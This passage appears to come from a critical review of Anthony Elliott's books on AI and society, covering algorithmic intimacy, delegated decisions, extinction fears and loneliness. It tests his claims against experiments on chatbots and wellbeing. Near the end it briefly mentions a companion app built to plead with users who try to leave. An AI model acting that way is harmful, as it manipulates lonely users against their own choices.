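Elliott continued his mobilities research after he became known for AI. In *Automated Horizons*, Elliott and Endo (2026) bring together Australian, European and Japanese scholars on how AI is affecting travel, transport and tourism, with chapters on cities, digital borders and people who move abroad for a better life. Hideki Endo is a sociologist of tourism at Ritsumeikan University in Kyoto. The contributors include Birtchnell, ten years after the first robotics grants, as well as Mimi Sheller and Ole B. Jensen, two of the best-known mobilities researchers.

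A German bookseller's page for Elliott and Endo's book quotes Katagiri, who calls it "epoch-making" but has worked with Elliott for many years and is hardly neutral. The other, slightly more informative endorsement is from the sociologist Deborah Lupton, who writes that the collection offers new ways of thinking about "algorithmic modernity". At least one prominent colleague is therefore willing to use Elliott's term, if only in a blurb.

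## What do his books on AI claim, and do the claims hold up?

In all four of his books on AI, Elliott argues that predictive software changes the people who rely on it, usually without their noticing. This claim is easy to accept. He also makes two stronger claims, that software makes close relationships shallower and that people who hand over their decisions may lose some of their ability to run their own lives. He has collected little evidence for either, but other researchers have recently run experiments that bear on both.

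### AI as part of daily life

Elliott (2019), in *The Culture of AI*, argues that most people picture AI as cyborgs and super-robots, when it is already changing how they work, travel and talk to each other. In a publisher's announcement, *Adrift in today's sea of AI*, he compares AI to electricity because both operate mostly out of sight. He also remarks that people now get furious with Siri, and that such frustration with an algorithm was almost inconceivable ten years earlier. However, people had already been getting angry at printers for decades.

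He doesn't think these changes are good or bad in themselves, since much depends on how people respond. UCD's *The Culture of AI* (2020), a summary of the book, describes conservationists using AI to track fish on the Great Barrier Reef, but also companies trading personal information without telling the people it describes. Elliott adds that users contribute to this surveillance whenever they like or share a post. He suggests that we may be moving from programming computers to "the programming of people", and cites Cambridge Analytica, which harvested data from millions of Facebook profiles to influence the 2016 American election. The company certainly took the data, but it is much less clear whether its adverts changed many votes, so the case is better evidence of surveillance than of programming.

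Elliott's firmest prediction is that robots will destroy many jobs. He calls robotics "largely collar blind", meaning it threatens office workers as well as manual ones. One of his examples is a bricklaying robot that can lay 3,000 bricks a day, while a builder lays about 500. But bricks per day is a poor measure of jobs lost, because the robot needs a mason working beside it and cheaper walls may lead people to build more of them.

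Elliott was right that AI was already part of daily life in 2019, but this was the easiest of his claims to establish because he counts so much as AI. He cites a figure that machines generate more than 60 per cent of internet traffic and describes this traffic as conversation between bots, but much of it is programs fetching pages. AI's presence in daily life also does not mean that future machines deserve less attention. Siri's faults in 2019 did not show what a far more capable system might do. The book is most useful to sociologists who are new to the subject, since he introduces many theorists and seldom takes sides between them.

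### Between sceptics and transformationalists

In *Making Sense of AI* (2022), Elliott discusses "sceptics", who deny that AI is a revolutionary change, and "transformationalists", who believe that it is creating an entirely new situation. He finds both views simplistic, as Dariusz Brzeziński explains in his *Book Review* (2023) of this book and the next. The labels echo the globalisation debates of the 1990s, in which David Held and other political scientists used the same terms. In Held's scheme, however, the transformationalists took the middle position that Elliott now wants for himself.

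Elliott compares how far the United States, China, the European Union and other places have adopted AI, then turns to work, inequality and surveillance. On work, he accepts that automation makes production more efficient but says that workers need more than "more skills, more retraining and more education", and should also be able to influence what place work has in their lives. For example, a call-centre worker whose employer brings in chatbots might get a course in data entry. Elliott would want her to have some say in what the chatbots do and how many hours she works afterwards. This is a sensible aim, but she would need a union, a law or a generous employer to achieve it. On inequality and surveillance, he likewise describes the effects of AI and then calls for a dialogue about new strategies.

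The sceptics' case looks much weaker than it did before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but how quickly workplaces and governments will change is still an open question. Elliott's middle position is more convincing on institutions, because he looks at them country by country and doesn't assume that AI will have the same effects everywhere.

Brzeziński, a sociologist at the Polish Academy of Sciences, praises both books highly. He borrows Zygmunt Bauman's distinction between intellectuals who design a perfect order and those who help people understand a confusing one, and calls Elliott an excellent "interpreter" of algorithmic modernity. That is a fair description, but Brzeziński raises no serious objections and doesn't test Elliott's claims against other evidence, so his review is more useful as a guide to the books than as support for their claims.

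### Closeness by software

*Algorithmic Intimacy* (2023) is about dating apps, therapy apps and artificial friends. Elliott's name for the kind of closeness they produce is also the book's title, and he gives it four features:

- technology engineers it, so it doesn't grow out of emotional involvement;
- users generally don't know how the algorithms work;
- the software reduces communication to what is probable, which makes it superficial;
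- people can carry on many such relationships at once.

A companion app illustrates how these features are supposed to work together. A nurse moves to a new city, works nights and has nobody to talk to at four in the morning. She could message a colleague, who might be asleep or bored with her, but the app always answers. Its makers have set how warm it sounds, so its friendliness doesn't depend on how she treats it. She can't see why it asks about her mother one night and her holidays the next. It builds each reply from what is likely to follow her last message, so she seldom gets the awkward question a friend might ask. She can also talk to it while messaging three other people. After some months, she finds it easier to open the app than to risk a real conversation.

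Elliott would say she has lost touch with part of herself as well as with her colleagues, because she no longer finds out what she feels when somebody disagrees with her. In his words, people become "excluded from the very thing they have most sought to protect", namely themselves.

Some of this story now has experimental support. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered a language model so that they could adjust its friendliness, then had 2,028 British adults talk to one version of it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. Over the same period, people became sadder about ending the conversations and felt less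 understood by the model. The nurse could therefore become more attached to her app while enjoying it less. The month of conversations brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

The same experiment gives less support to the idea that users shut themselves off from their emotions. Participants rated their comfort in sharing personal information with the model at 68 out of 100 on average, well above the other signs of attachment that Kirk and colleagues measured. Telling a machine about a feeling may not be the same as facing it, but Elliott would need a way to distinguish them. His argument that software based on probability must be superficial is also weak. A language model generates words by probability and can still produce a searching question for the nurse about her mother. Where such software is shallow, that may have more to do with what companies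 train it to do than with its use of probability.

Personal conversations with AI can also leave people lonelier. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a randomly chosen half of their French participants to have at least one such conversation a day for 28 days. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) puts the total number of participants at 12,365. Those who talked to AI enjoyed the conversations, but they became lonelier and less satisfied with life, and ate more dinners alone. The change may have been tiny, since the economists designed the trial to detect an effect as small as 0.06 standard deviations, according to its registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026). People who seek out these conversations may also react differently from those told to have them.

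How much a chatbot eases loneliness depends largely on who else the person could have talked to. In a two-week experiment with 296 new university students, only those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). A supportive chatbot did no better than a one-sentence diary. But Osmonbekov describes a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, and some of them may not have had a stranger to text instead.

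Elliott does allow for good outcomes. He ends the book with three types of algorithmic intimacy. In the "conventional" type, software organises personal and professional relations, as when a couple share a calendar. The "cohesive" type helps people agree and cooperate, as when a family uses an AI tool to work out who will look after a grandparent. The "individualized" type encourages imagination and self-reflection. The nurse's app could belong here if she used it to work out what to say to her colleague. This example suggests that the types describe ways of using software better than the software itself, since the same app could fit more than one type in a single evening.

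### Handing over decisions

In *Algorithms of anxiety*, Elliott (2024) thinks algorithms have made people worry more about the future, despite the widespread hope that they would let people control it and so stop worrying. His explanation is that choices make people anxious, so they outsource them to software and feel relieved until the next choice, which they outsource too. Meanwhile, the software learns from what they accept and offers more of the same.

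Elliott takes from the sociologist Helga Nowotny the idea that a prediction can help make itself true. Suppose a man lets Netflix pick what he watches. He watches a crime drama, so Netflix suggests others, and after a year both he and the company think of him as someone who likes crime dramas. Elliott also takes from the French thinker Jacques Ellul the idea that people often adopt a technique because it exists and only afterwards find a purpose for it. In his 2024 interview with the Blog of the APA, Elliott grants that delegating choices has benefits but says it "can also narrow our interests or constrain our desires".

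Software could well narrow the interests of a man who watches crime dramas, but Elliott is less convincing about why people delegate choices to it. In an interview, he says that users of Netflix, Spotify and Uber want to avoid uncertainty and escape the "emotional torments" of dealing with other people, but most people who order an Uber just want to get home. He also says that people are tormented by "no greater anxiety" than the need to find software to decide for them, which is hard to believe of people who are struggling to pay their rent. People have long left choices to travel agents, matchmakers and relatives, and a person who stops agonising over small choices may have more time for large ones. To show that software narrows people's interests, a researcher would have to compare what similar people watch, read or do with and without it.

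In his 2025 *Book Review*, James Smithies makes a different objection, that critics of algorithms often mistake one component of digital technology for the whole. Algorithms run inside a much larger system of interfaces, networks, servers and microchips, so he would rather speak of digital modernity than algorithmic modernity. He also says this mistake leaves readers feeling powerless, and he wants to hear about people who have used digital media for political activism or sustainable journalism, and about rural Chinese communities that resisted mobile phones.

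Elliott is right about the component. Netflix's recommendations matter more because the next episode starts automatically, which is a feature of the interface. A viewer who wants to watch less may benefit more from turning off autoplay than from a better algorithm. Regulators also need to know which part of a service causes a problem before they can act on it.

The complaint about powerlessness is a weaker objection because a depressing account can be true. Smithies partly concedes this. He calls Elliott's approach the braver one in some ways, praises the use of Freud, and considers the book an important contribution to the study of modernity. But Smithies's examples show that people sometimes refuse technology or use it for their own purposes, and Elliott's account of delegation should allow for this.

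Elliott's most recent claim is milder. Paris IAS describes a project for September 2026 in which he set out to argue that outsourcing decisions does "not necessarily erode agency" but has the capacity to do so. This is only partly a retreat. In a 2024 interview he had already said that delegation "can" narrow people's interests, though he also said, without qualification, that algorithmic predictions serve as substitutes for individual agency. The 2026 claim is easier to defend, but hardly anyone would deny it. To make it informative, Elliott would have to say when delegation does harm, which might depend on whether people can reverse a decision or how much they care about it. The project's comparison of public and personal life and its study of how people experience delegation could help him find out.

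### Human extinction as a fear

Elliott writes about human extinction as something that people fear. In the interview with the Blog of the APA, he lists more than a dozen fears of the digital age, including information overload, surveillance cameras, deepfakes and AI that outstrips human intelligence. He ends with the "mother of all AI fears", that AI will destroy humanity. He doesn't estimate there how likely this is, and neither Brzeziński nor Smithies reports an estimate from the books. In 2019 he thought that apocalyptic fears missed the point, according to a *Times Higher Education* article that the publisher quotes. That view was about what deserves attention, so it doesn't show whether he thinks extinction is probable.

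Fears are worth studying whether or not they are justified, because a sociologist can find out whom people blame and what they do about it. But Elliott doesn't assess whether the fears about AI are justified. His list mixes things that had already happened by 2024, such as deepfakes, with a catastrophe that could happen only once. It is little help to a reader who wants to know which fears to take most seriously.

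Elliott wants governments, technology companies and the public to work together on the "emotional literacy" he called for in 2024. He seems to mean that people should be able to work out what they want before they see a prediction of it. Schools could teach some of this, but lessons would not change a companion app designed to plead with users who try to leave. Elliott doesn't say in the interview what companies should stop doing or what governments should require of them. He was a little more concrete in 2019, when he called for digital literacy, online safety and early legislation. HotTopics' *Book Review*, written for business readers, also found that *Algorithms of Anxiety* offered few frameworks for action.

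### The loneliness paradox

Elliott's 2026 project in Grenoble was about what he calls the "loneliness paradox", which MaCI defines as people being more socially isolated even as they appear more digitally connected than ever. He planned to study predictive software in relationships, automated therapy, and how people in different cultures use companion software. The definition leaves open whether technology isolates people or isolated people turn to technology. In 1998 the psychologist Robert Kraut and his colleagues described a similar "Internet paradox", in which a social technology seemed to make people less sociable. When they went back to the same people a few years later, most of the harm had disappeared.

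Kraut also worked on the most useful recent experiment on the question. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or, as a control, one day. Most used AI mainly for practical tasks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also met more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, when participants could use AI again, the difference was 0.16. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have got from AI, such as a recipe. The effects are small. About 26 per cent of the control group dropped out before the end, against 14 per cent of the two-week group, which could have distorted the comparison. But the experiment supports Elliott's suspicion that AI can isolate people, and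 extends it to people who don't use AI for company. It can't show whether society as a whole has become lonelier.

Zhao and colleagues also asked participants how autonomous and competent they felt, which bears on Elliott's argument about delegation. The groups didn't differ significantly at the end of the two weeks, but at the later follow-up, those who had gone without AI for longer scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on both. The autonomy result was borderline after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Participants were also reporting feelings, and those who had gone two weeks without ChatGPT may simply have been pleased that they managed it. To find out whether delegation had narrowed participants' lives, the researchers would have needed to record what participants chose to do.
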